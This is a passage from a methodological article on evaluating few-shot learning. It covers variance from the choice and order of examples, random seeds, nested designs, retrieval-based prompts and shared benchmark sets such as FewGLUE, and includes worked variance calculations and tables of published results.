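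The results behind that average differ widely. The table gives the standard deviation of scores across example sets, in points, for five of the models. DBPedia and AG News are classification tasks, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems.

| Model | AG News | DBPedia | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
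| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model in the experiment, is very stable on three of these tasks but very unstable on MMLU. Llama 3 8B varies by 13 points on DBPedia. Its average accuracy on that task is only 33 percent, compared with 78 percent for a smaller Llama model, so the problem may be something basic, such as the answer format. Neither GPT-5 nano nor the DeepSeek model is unusually stable, though both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

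The drop from 11 or 14 points in the early experiments to about two is only partly due to better models, because Li and colleagues also used more examples and balanced the classes. The drop is smaller on AG News, the only task in both experiments. GPT-J and OPT-13B had standard deviations of 3.8 and 5.9 points with four examples, and Li and colleagues' models average 2.8 points with eight. Some of the newer figures may also include noise unrelated to the examples. If a model samples its answers at random, its accuracy on 500 items can vary by up to 2.2 points with the same prompt, and Li and colleagues recorded only one accuracy per prompt.

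Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested how much correctly labelled examples can reduce a model's accuracy. They started with 32 film-review examples and replaced some or all of them with edited versions. For example, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative to match. Every example was still correct, but when all 32 were edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 56.9 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2 to 66.0 percent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the reversal as part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews. When they replaced the reviews with neutral factual sentences instead, accuracy fell only slightly.

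The edits barely affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, which have about 30 billion parameters, but smaller models in both families lost accuracy. The examples were deliberately awkward, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy varies between ordinary random draws of examples. The results suggest that recent larger models depend less on the particular examples, at least on an easy task. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the largest commercial models.

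### Whether examples still help

Qiu and colleagues also compared prompts with and without examples on ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy with no examples and with eight unedited ones.

| Model | Medium, none | Medium, eight | Hard, none | Hard, eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 72.9 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
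| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

The two weakest models gain up to 20 points from examples. The others gain at most five, and two of them do slightly worse on the hard puzzles when given examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in models from 2024 and earlier, on statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by 25 points but lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, by seven.

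Worked solutions, which include the reasoning as well as the answer, now seem to add little in strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested them on GSM8K after correcting an error in common evaluation software that had understated accuracy without examples. In recent strong models, worked solutions mainly brought the answers into the expected format and did not improve the reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked solutions from the dataset significantly lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. It suggests that adapting to the examples' style and format distracts a model, and that this outweighs the benefit once the model can already reason well. It therefore recommends measuring reasoning with prompts that contain no examples. Such prompts also eliminate the variation in scores caused by the choice of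 examples.

Examples still help when the labels follow a convention that is not evident from the test item. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, gave Llama 3 8B one random example per class. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on film reviews, where it was already 94.7 percent, but by 11.2 points on AG News and 14.6 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another.

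### Prompts with hundreds of examples

These recent measurements stop at about 30 examples per prompt, so the effect of using hundreds has to be inferred. The label mix should vary much less from prompt to prompt. In random draws from a balanced two-class pool, the share of positive examples has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points with four examples, 9 with 32 and 2.5 with 400. Large sets drawn from the same pool also overlap, with two random sets of 400 from a pool of 1,000 sharing about 160 examples and two sets of 1,000 differing only in order. Part of any fall in the spread of scores would therefore come from the limited size of the pool, not from the model becoming less sensitive to the choice of examples.

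The order of examples may still matter in a long prompt, however, because only one example comes last and the model may not give the others equal weight. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1 percent with the edited examples last and 70.1 percent with them first. Llama-3.1-8B did better with them last, scoring 92.8 percent compared with 85.2 percent. Lu and colleagues added examples to prompts for GPT-2 models and found that the effect of order remained large and sometimes grew. GPT-2 models are old and small, but these results are a reason to measure the spread in scores for long prompts before assuming that it has disappeared.

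### Why GPT-3's scores seemed insensitive

GPT-3's developers told Schick and Schütze in personal correspondence that the choice of examples made little difference to GPT-3, so it is unclear what they compared. On most tasks, the developers gave GPT-3 a new set of examples for every test item, which would hide the effect of the examples even if it were large.

Suppose a test has *n* items and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Let *c<sub>i</sub>*(*E*) be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly with example set *E*, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all possible sets, ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, is the item's success rate. Wang, Yang and colleagues estimate this rate by running each training query with many random sets. The expected score is the average of the success rates, μ, whether all items share one set or each gets its own. The variance of the score, however, depends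 on the procedure. If all the items share one set, it is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\rho_i(1-\rho_i)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c_j)$$

The covariances in the second sum measure how much the model tends to get items right or wrong together. A set of examples that tilts the model towards "Negative" makes it mislabel many positive reviews at once, so many of these covariances are positive. Because there are *n*(*n* − 1) of them, dividing by *n*² does not make this part of the variance shrink as the test grows.

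With a fresh, independent set for each item, the covariances are all zero and only the first sum remains:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{fresh sets})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\rho_i(1-\rho_i)\le\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}$$

This variance falls in proportion to 1/*n*, and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√*n*, because each set of examples now affects only one answer, and the effects of good and bad sets average out over the test.

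When Chang and Jia tested OPT-13B on film reviews with one prompt for all 1,000 items, the average score across prompts was 68.5 percent and the standard deviation was 14.0 points. With a fresh prompt for each item, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be at most 1.5 points. Someone who repeated the test with new random draws would then get almost the same score each time, and might wrongly conclude that the choice of examples hardly matters.

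Scores from fresh sets are good estimates of μ, but they contain almost no information about the spread between draws or the lower tail. For GPT-3's SuperGLUE results, Brown and colleagues used one set for all items on MultiRC and on WSC, a task of identifying what a pronoun refers to. The scores on the other six tasks, including CB and RTE, estimate the average over draws. So when Schick and Schütze compared PET with GPT-3 on CB and RTE, they compared PET's score on one set with GPT-3's average over many.

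Schick and Schütze's own explanation is that GPT-3 gains too little from examples for a poor set to do much harm. As evidence, they point out that for most tasks and model sizes, GPT-3 did only slightly better with 32 examples than with one, and sometimes did worse. They also tested XLNet, a smaller language model, by using the same 32 examples either to train it with PET or as part of the prompt. Its accuracy on CB was 88.7 percent after training, but only 56.3 percent with the examples in the prompt.

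This explanation may be partly right, but a small average gain does not imply a small spread. Some sets of examples may raise the score while others lower it, and these effects can cancel out in the average. In the previous section, one example per class lowered CLAP's score on average, and the spread was very large.

A better test gives the full GPT-3 the same set of examples for every item, then repeats the test with other sets. Lu and colleagues did this on a small scale, using two sets in 12 orders each. The standard deviation was only 0.6 points on film reviews, but it was 2.8 on RTE, 5.1 on CB and 7.3 on Subj. Two sets are too few for a precise estimate, and most of these prompts had four examples, where Brown and colleagues had used 32. Still, the results suggest that the developers' statement holds for easy sentiment tasks but is too strong as a general claim.

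### Examples retrieved for each test item

Some systems choose examples deliberately for each test item. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) introduced KATE, which searches a labelled pool for the examples closest in meaning to the test item and puts them in the prompt. It did much better than random selection on several tasks.

The score depends on the language model, the retriever and the pool of examples. In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (2026) changed only the retriever. For each test item, they found the 20 most similar examples in the pool, had a second model estimate how useful each would be, and kept the eight with the highest estimates. Compared with taking the eight most similar examples, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by 4.5 or 6.3 points, depending on the second model. On a leaderboard that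 listed only "Qwen3-1.7B, 8-shot", this gain would appear to come from the language model.

Retrieval can also do much of the classification itself. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) sorts user requests by intent, using a retriever trained to predict which examples have the same label as the test item. A simplified analysis in the paper assumes that the language model answers correctly whenever at least one example in the prompt has the right label. With 50 equally common intents, five random examples would include the right one about 10 percent of the time. If each of five retrieved examples independently had a 60 percent chance of matching, at least one would match about 99 percent of the time. The language model may then need to do little more than copy the label of the most similar request.

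In the first section's notation, the example set *E* for such a system is the entire pool. Each prompt may contain eight examples, but the system has access to every label in the pool, which may hold thousands, so its results are not comparable with those of a method that has only eight labels. Meta-Sel's retriever also ranks candidates the same way every time, so repeated runs select the same examples and the score can look stable. To measure how much the score depends on the labelled data, a researcher has to draw a new pool, retrain any part of the retriever that learned from the old one, and rerun the whole test.

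## What a random seed changes

Few-shot papers often report a score "averaged over five seeds". A random seed controls only the choices that the code ties to it, so the five runs may have used five different example sets, trained five times on the same set, or varied both the examples and the randomness in training. These experiments support different claims, even though their reported results look alike.

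Recent papers use seeds in all three ways. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) draws a different example set with each of five seeds at each shot count. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) train on one fixed dataset with three different seeds. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier benchmarks in their field averaged three runs, each with a new example set and new training randomness.

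Suppose a method has a draw-to-draw spread σ of 4.9 points and a training spread τ of 2 points, where τ is the standard deviation of scores from repeated training on any one example set. The table shows what a paper would typically report after five runs, and how far the average of those runs would typically lie from μ, the average score over all example sets.

| What changes between runs | Reported standard deviation | Typical error as an estimate of μ |
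|---|---:|---:|
| Training seed only | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Example set and training seed | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Example set only | 4.9 to 5.3 | 2.4 to 3.0 |

The experiment with the smallest standard deviation gives the worst estimate of μ because all five runs use the same example set, and more training runs on that set cannot average out a lucky draw of examples. It is still the right experiment for a claim about that particular set, whose score it estimates to within about 0.9 points. The last row is a range because a training seed that raises the score on one example set may or may not raise it on the others.

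### What a seed can control

A single seed may govern any of these choices, and a careful experiment gives each its own.

| Choice | What a new seed changes |
|---|---|
| Example set | Which labelled items the method receives |
| Train–validation split | Which of those items train the model and which help to choose its settings |
| Order | The sequence of items during training or in a prompt |
| Initialisation | The starting values of new parameters |
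| Dropout | Which parts of the network switch off at each training step |
| Output sampling | Which words a language model picks from its probabilities |

The code can also fail to pass the seed to every source of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled initialisation and dropout, but the training library shuffled the data with a separate generator. All three seeds therefore gave the same data order, which one extra line of code would have prevented. As a result, the published standard deviations leave out the variation caused by data order.

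Random sampling of outputs can also change a trained model's scores. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most probable word, which in theory removes this randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the scores of AI agents still varied from run to run at temperature 0. For one combination of model and agent, the variation was larger at temperature 0 (1.2 percent) than at 0.6 (0.7 percent).

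### Separating the draw from the training

To measure σ and τ separately, a researcher can use a nested design, which means drawing several example sets and training several times on each. If the test items stay the same, the law of total variance splits the variance of a single run's score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_E\left(\mathbb{E}_r[s\mid E]\right)}_{\sigma^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_E\left[\mathrm{Var}_r(s\mid E)\right]}_{\tau^2}$$

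The first part is the variance between example sets once the randomness of training has averaged out. The second is the variance between training runs on the same set, averaged over sets. Here is a small invented example with three sets and three training seeds per set.

| Example set | Three scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 4 |
| 2 | 70, 72, 74 | 72 | 4 |
| 3 | 65, 67, 69 | 67 | 4 |

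The variance within each set is 4, so the training spread τ is 2 points. The variance of the three means is 25, but this slightly overstates σ², because each mean of three trainings still includes a training variance of 4/3. Subtracting that gives 23.7, so the draw-to-draw spread σ is about 4.9 points. The draw accounts for roughly 86 percent of the total variance of 27.7.

The nine runs share only three sets of examples, so treating them as independent measurements of μ understates the standard error, giving about 1.6 points instead of the 2.9 calculated from the three set means. Three sets are also too few to estimate the spread between sets well. If the set means are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 2.6 to 31 points. With 20 sets and the same observed standard deviation, it would run from 3.8 to 7.3 points.

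Kang and colleagues used this design for their 20 draws. With three training seeds per draw, every method with training randomness needed 60 runs per dataset and shot count, or 3,300 in all. They reserved 30 percent of each dataset as the pool and tested on the other 70 percent every time. Averaging the three trainings within each draw still leaves a third of the training variance in the measured spread. If σ and τ were equal, the measured spread would be about 15 percent too large, compared with 41 percent with one training per draw.

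Repeated training is less useful to someone who only wants μ. With *J* example sets and *R* trainings on each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}+\frac{\tau^2}{JR}$$

With 60 runs of the hypothetical method, the standard error of the mean score is 0.7 points if each run uses a different set of labelled examples, 1.1 points if 20 sets are used for three runs each, and 2.8 points if three sets are used for 20 runs each.

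The same arithmetic applies to trainings and the outputs sampled from each trained model. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained one image generator 25 times and drew ten batches of images from each copy. FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones, varied 3.2 times as much between trainings as between batches. Drawing ten times as many images from one copy would shrink the sampling noise by a factor of about 3.2 but would not reduce the differences between trainings.

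Doing many runs does not by itself separate the sources of variation. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 training sets at each of nine sizes, from 10 to 2,000 items, for methods that predict a number along with its uncertainty. On one dataset, at one method's worst training-set size, a single run had only a 5.9 percent chance of landing within 10 percent of the average over the 50 runs, which is a strong argument against relying on one run. But initialisation changed along with the training set, so the results don't show how much of the variation came from each.

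### How far training alone moves a score

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues made the best-known early measurement in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, using one seed for the starting values of the output layer and another for the order of the training data. On three tasks they tried all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each kind, and on the fourth they tried 225 combinations. They used full training sets of 2,500 to 67,000 items, and some runs on the smaller sets failed to learn the task at all.

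On RTE, the smallest task, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points across all runs. It still averaged 6.6 among runs with the same initialisation and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two factors matter about equally. By the law of total variance, fixing the initialisation removes only about 9 percent of the variance, and fixing the order about 6 percent. Most of the remaining variance comes from particular combinations of the two, so an initialisation that does well with one data order may do badly with another.

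Dodge and colleagues also showed how much keeping the best run can raise a score. Their best BERT run on RTE scored 77.3 percent, while earlier papers had reported about 70. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, their best BERT run scored higher than the published result for RoBERTa, a newer model.

The problem persists in newer models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training datasets because accuracy would not improve. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the initialisation and data order. Across three runs, the score varied by 7.7 points, more than the largest effect of data or training recipe they had measured, which was 6.3 points. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41 percent of items, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the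 other two. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 seeds per version, and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

*Projected Distillation* (2026) reports a much wider range on mathematics problems. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no variation for ordinary fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions, but more for a second method.

| Experiment | Scores under different training seeds | Standard deviation |
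|---|---:|---:|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 | 4.4 |
| *Projected Distillation*, mathematics | 74.9, 31.1, 68.8 | 23.7 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ordinary fine-tuning | 52.2, 52.2, 52.0 | 0.1 |
| *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, second method | 69.9, 66.5, 67.0, 66.5 | 1.6 |

Training noise evidently depends on the method and the task, so a researcher cannot use another paper's estimate of it. In two of these experiments, one run scored far below the others. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, and an average over three seeds depends heavily on whether it includes a failed run. Repeated sampling from a finished model would not reveal the risk of a failed run. In *Projected Distillation*, repeated sampling typically changed scores by only about 0.6 points on the larger tests.

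These experiments used far more data than a few-shot task provides. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) measured training noise on fixed ten-shot sets, using a method that teaches a model to find objects in specialised images. Scores varied by 20 to 28 percent of their value across seeds. The paper therefore treats differences of less than about one point on a single dataset as ties. The average score is 14.2.

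Training noise can also look like an effect of the amount of data. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. Under seed 42, the error rate fell from 4.9 percent with 2,000 training items to 3.5 percent with 2,600. They then retrained on the same training sets at four sizes under three new seeds. The average error rates were 3.97, 4.03, 4.07 and 4.07 percent, so more data no longer reduced the error. Under seed 42, a confidence interval for the change between two of the sizes had excluded zero, but it covered only the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

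### Isolating one factor among several

A prompted model has no initialisation, but its score can still depend on which labelled pool the experimenter has, which examples go into the prompt and in what order. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, devised a method for measuring one such factor at a time. To study the choice of examples, for instance, it works as follows:

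1. Fix every other factor at a random setting, then run the model with ten different choices of examples. Record the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores.
2. Repeat this with new random settings for the other factors, 20 times for prompted models and 100 times for trained ones.
3. Average the standard deviations. This is the contributed deviation *c*, the effect of the factor under study.
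4. Take the standard deviation of the means. This is the mitigated deviation *m*, the effect of everything else.
5. In a separate batch with the same total number of runs, vary all the factors at once. The standard deviation of these scores is the overall deviation *g*.

The importance score is then

$$\text{importance}=\frac{c-m}{g}$$

A score above zero means that the factor moves results more than all the others together. For Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the choice of examples on SST-2 had *c* = 0.744, *m* = 0.338 and *g* = 1.043, so its importance was 0.39. (All the deviations are in points of F1.)

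Pecher and colleagues compared this method with two common shortcuts. One changes every factor in every run, and the other fixes the remaining factors once. For both shortcuts, they counted a factor as important if its deviation was at least half of *g*, which here is 0.52.

| Factor (Zephyr, SST-2) | Everything varies | Others fixed once | Full method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled pool | 1.122 | 1.004 | 0.863 |
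| Data split | 1.185 | 0.402 | 0.664 |
| Order of examples | 1.138 | 0.957 | 0.456 |
| Choice of examples | 1.052 | 0.406 | 0.744 |

When all four factors vary at once, each row measures the same total spread, so the factors look equally important. Fixing the other three at a single setting gives a different number for each factor, but those numbers depend on the setting the researcher happened to choose. Here, that setting made order look more than twice as influential as the choice of examples, but over 20 settings the choice of examples had the larger effect.

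### Reading the importance score

The score subtracts one standard deviation from another, although only variances add. For the choice of examples in Zephyr, *c* and *m* sum to 1.08, but the runs that produced them had a total standard deviation of 0.83. The square root of *c*² + *m*² is 0.82, close to that total. The sign of the score is unaffected, since *c* exceeds *m* exactly when *c*² exceeds *m*², but its size is not a share of the variance. Here the score is 0.39, while *c*² is about 83 percent of *c*² + *m*². The score can also exceed 1, as it did for data order with one meta-learning algorithm, where it reached 1.31 because *g* came from a separate batch of runs that varied much less.

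The contributed deviation also includes effects that a factor has only in combination with others. For the smaller model Flan-T5, the labelled pool, the data split and the choice of examples each seem to account for about 90 percent of the total variance on SST-2. These shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so they can't come from three separate causes. All three measurements probably capture part of the same effect, because a new split or pool also puts new examples in the prompt.

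The amount of testing also affects how important a factor appears. Pecher and colleagues first measured Flan-T5 with 100 settings of the other factors and the full test set, then with ten settings and 500 test items. The smaller experiment had more noise in *m*, and the importance of the choice of examples dropped from 0.57 to 0.14, although the deviation it contributed barely changed.

### Choice of examples against order

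For in-context learning, Pecher and colleagues found that the choice of examples was usually the most important factor, with an average importance score of 0.25 across models and datasets. The order of examples was less consistently important than earlier work had suggested. Excluding Zephyr, its score averaged −0.28 on tasks with two classes and 0.16 on tasks with more. Minimal prompt formats often made order more important, especially in the smallest model.

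The choice of examples mattered less as more were added, in every model and dataset tested. For Zephyr on SST-2, its importance score fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten. At 0.02, the choice still had about as much effect as all the other factors combined. Adding examples had no consistent effect on the importance of their order.

Li and colleagues seem to disagree about order, but they compared it with the choice of examples alone, while the importance score compares it with everything else combined. In their experiment on newer models, new example sets gave an average standard deviation of 2.25 points, only 14 percent more than the 1.97 from new orders. The contributed deviations from Pecher and colleagues allow the same comparison between order and the choice of examples.

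| Dataset (classes) | LLaMA-2 13B, choice | LLaMA-2 13B, order | Mistral 7B, choice | Mistral 7B, order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 (2) | 3.5 | 1.2 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| CoLA, grammaticality (2) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| MRPC, paraphrase (2) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| AG News (4) | 5.1 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| TREC (6) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| SNIPS, intent of a request (7) | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
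| DBPedia (14) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With two or four classes, the choice of examples matters more than their order in every case. With six or more classes, order matters about as much, and sometimes more. All the classification tasks that Li and colleagues used have at least four classes, so the two studies largely agree.

Li and colleagues' figure of 2.25 points is probably too high an estimate of how much scores vary between draws of examples. They compared example sets under one order at a time, so a set scored higher if it happened to suit that order. If order effects were entirely specific to each set, averaging over many orders would reduce the figure to about 1.1 points. The true figure for their models is probably between 1.1 and 2.25 points.

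Pecher and colleagues tested models that are small and old by current standards, and ran the three larger ones at reduced numerical precision. Zephyr averaged only 60 percent on SST-2, perhaps partly because it tended to give more detailed answers than the task required. Zephyr's fall from 0.39 to 0.02 is therefore weak evidence about current models that classify nearly every review correctly.

All seven language datasets were also classification tasks, and reasoning may behave differently. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, with the same worked solutions in five random orders. The spread in scores between orders grew as the number of solutions increased. It stayed low on classification tasks with an earlier model of the same size.

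## Comparing methods on one shared example set

Schick and Schütze wanted to compare PET with GPT-3 but could not train PET on GPT-3's examples. On most tasks, GPT-3 was given different examples for each test item. For the remaining tasks, they requested the example sets but could not obtain them. They therefore drew their own 32 examples for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks and published them as FewGLUE, together with the unlabelled items, so that later methods could train on the same data.

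FewGLUE is based on the argument that all methods should use the same example set. A method's score depends on its example set, so if two methods train on different sets, part of the gap between them is luck. This dependence is clear for PET, which beat GPT-3 with two example sets and lost with another. It is weaker for methods that barely use their examples. A shared set only partly solves the problem, because it removes only the luck that the methods have in common.

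### How much luck a shared set removes

Let *A* and *B* be the scores of two methods. The variance of the gap between them is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If each method gets its own random set, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up.

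Suppose methods A and B each have a standard deviation of 5 points across draws of labelled examples, their scores on the same draw have a correlation of 0.8, and A is better by 2 points on average. If each method gets a separate draw, the variance of the gap between their scores is 25 + 25 = 50, so its standard deviation is 7.1 points. If they share a draw, the variance is 25 + 25 − 40 = 10, and the standard deviation is 3.2 points. Assuming the gap is normally distributed, B scores higher than A 39 percent of the time on separate draws and 26 percent of the time on a shared one.

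Sharing therefore helps, but comparing methods on a single shared set still ranks the worse one higher about one time in four. The error rate would be one in 20 if method A's true lead were 5.2 points with a shared set, or 11.6 points with separate sets.

The benefit depends heavily on the correlation. The table keeps the spreads at 5 points and the true lead at 2.

| Correlation between the methods' scores | Standard deviation of the gap on a shared set | Worse method wins |
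|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 8.7 | 41% |
| 0 | 7.1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 10% |

A shared example set is no better than separate sets if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across sets, and slightly worse if they are negatively correlated, because a set that helps one method then tends to hurt the other.

A method's score can be split into three parts: its average, the set's general difficulty for all methods, and the set's fit to this method in particular. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, general difficulty has a variance of 20 and fit has a variance of 5 for each method. When both methods use the same set, general difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. The fit terms for A and B remain, and their variances add up to 10.

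Testing two methods on the same examples does little to reduce the noise in their comparison if one is much less stable than the other, even when their scores are highly correlated. In the one-shot medical experiments by Kang and colleagues, the average draw-to-draw spread was 6.95 points for CoOp and 0.60 for Tip-Adapter. The gap between the two methods would have a standard deviation of 6.98 points on separate draws. Shared draws would reduce it only to 6.35 even with perfect correlation, because Tip-Adapter's score varies too little to offset the changes in CoOp's.

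Sharing an example set also leaves training randomness in the comparison, because each method's training runs vary separately. If both methods in the first example also had a training spread of 2 points, the worse one would score higher 32 percent of the time after one training run each on the shared set. Averaging three runs per method would lower this to 29 percent. More runs would bring it closer to 26 percent but never below.

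### When a whole field uses the same set

A result on one set is a result about that set. This matters more when many papers use it, because they all inherit the same luck. Suppose ten teams compare A and B and pool their results. (Training randomness is left out here.)

| How the ten teams choose examples | Worse method wins |
|---|---:|
| Every team uses the same published set | 26% |
| Every team draws separate sets for A and B | 19% |
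| Every team draws one set and uses it for both A and B | 2% |

If every team uses the published set, the tenth team adds nothing to what the first team found. If each method gets a separate draw of examples, each comparison is noisier, but the errors differ from team to team and partly cancel. If each team draws its own set and runs all the competing methods on it, the comparisons are less noisy and the errors still partly cancel across teams. This suggests that the valuable part of FewGLUE's argument is giving competing methods the same examples, and that a field doesn't need to settle on a single set for years.

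Some benchmarks already use several example sets and give the same ones to each method. In *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025) compared ways of adapting an image model to aerial and satellite photographs. They drew three sets at each of five shot counts, gave every trained method the same three, and tested on the full test set each time.

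The usual argument for using a single example set is that repeating the experiment with many sets takes too much computing time. According to *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), image classification researchers commonly repeat the draw of examples many times, and general recommendations call for at least 100 repetitions. Models that also have to locate objects are much larger and take longer to adapt, so the same number of repetitions is often impractical.

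Researchers can also tune their methods to a permanent set without meaning to. Suppose they try 20 variants of a method that are all equally good on average, and the variants' scores on the published set differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the example above. The best of the 20 will typically score 4.2 points higher than the average variant. Rerunning it on the same set will reproduce this advantage, but on a new set the advantage will disappear. Schick and Schütze limited this risk by reusing the settings from their previous paper, although such settings can still reflect earlier test scores. A simple safeguard is to rerun the top two methods on a set that was not used to develop either.

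A shared example set can also suit one kind of method better than another. FewGLUE's 32 examples for MultiRC, a task with long passages, total more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and ALBERT, the language model that PET used, only 512, so neither could take all 32 examples in one prompt. PET could still learn from all of them because it trains on them separately. Models that accept longer prompts don't have this problem, but different examples can still suit different models.

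### Whether rankings survive a new draw

Mueller, Krone and colleagues (2022), in *Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Few-shot Text Classification*, tested this on two collections of user requests. Snips has seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book, and ATIS has 20 intents related to air travel. They further trained T5, a language model that writes out its answers, on requests paired with the names of their intents. One version of the training hides the intent's name and trains the model to restore it, another hides random words from the request and the name together, and the third trains the model to classify the request.

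The main experiment used one example set per dataset and averaged five training seeds. These were the accuracies with one example per intent:

| Method | Snips | ATIS |
|---|---:|---:|
| T5 | 71.1 | 45.8 |
| T5, trained further on requests alone | 74.9 | 66.9 |
| New method, classifying requests | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| New method, restoring random words | 80.9 | 67.0 |
| New method, restoring intent names | 88.7 | 68.7 |

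Mueller and colleagues then drew five new one-shot sets and averaged scores over training seeds within each set. On Snips, the ranking of methods was largely stable and all their conclusions held. Scores varied more on ATIS, where the version that restores random words no longer beat T5 trained further on requests alone, and the version that classifies requests became more competitive. The version that restores intent names still ranked first on both datasets.

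The original gaps explain most of this. On Snips, the winner led by almost eight points. On ATIS, the random-words version had led the baseline by only 0.1 points, so the change in their order is unsurprising. It is more notable that the winner stayed first on ATIS, since its original lead was only 1.7 points. However, the ATIS draws varied less than they might seem to, because some intents appear only once in the training data and every draw that covers them contains the same example.

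A larger upset came from object detection, where a model finds each object in a photograph and draws a box around it. A popular benchmark built on the PASCAL VOC photographs has five new classes, which in its first version are bird, bus, cow, sofa and motorbike. Several papers had trained on the same published examples of these classes. In *Frustratingly Simple Few-Shot Object Detection*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed TFA, which trains a detector on the classes with plenty of data, then fine-tunes only its last layers on a few examples. They first tested TFA on the published examples, then repeated the experiment on up to 40 random sets.

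With one object per class, TFA scored 39.8 AP50 on the published set but averaged 25.3 over 30 random sets. AP50 is a measure of detection accuracy that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Wang and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about six points between runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one random set in 100 would give TFA a score as high as the published set did.

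On the published sets, TFA's score unexpectedly fell from 39.8 with one object per class to 36.1 with two, despite the extra data. Over the random sets, a stricter version of the score rose from 14.2 with one object per class to 21.7 with two.

TFA's main rival, FSRW, is a meta-learning method whose developers had published the original sets. With one object per class, FSRW scored 14.8 on the published set and averaged 14.2 on random ones. TFA still did better on the random sets, but its lead shrank from 25 points to 11. The published set seems to have raised TFA's score by about 15 points and FSRW's hardly at all. The comparison was fair only in that both methods trained on the same objects, which did not cancel TFA's luck with the published set.

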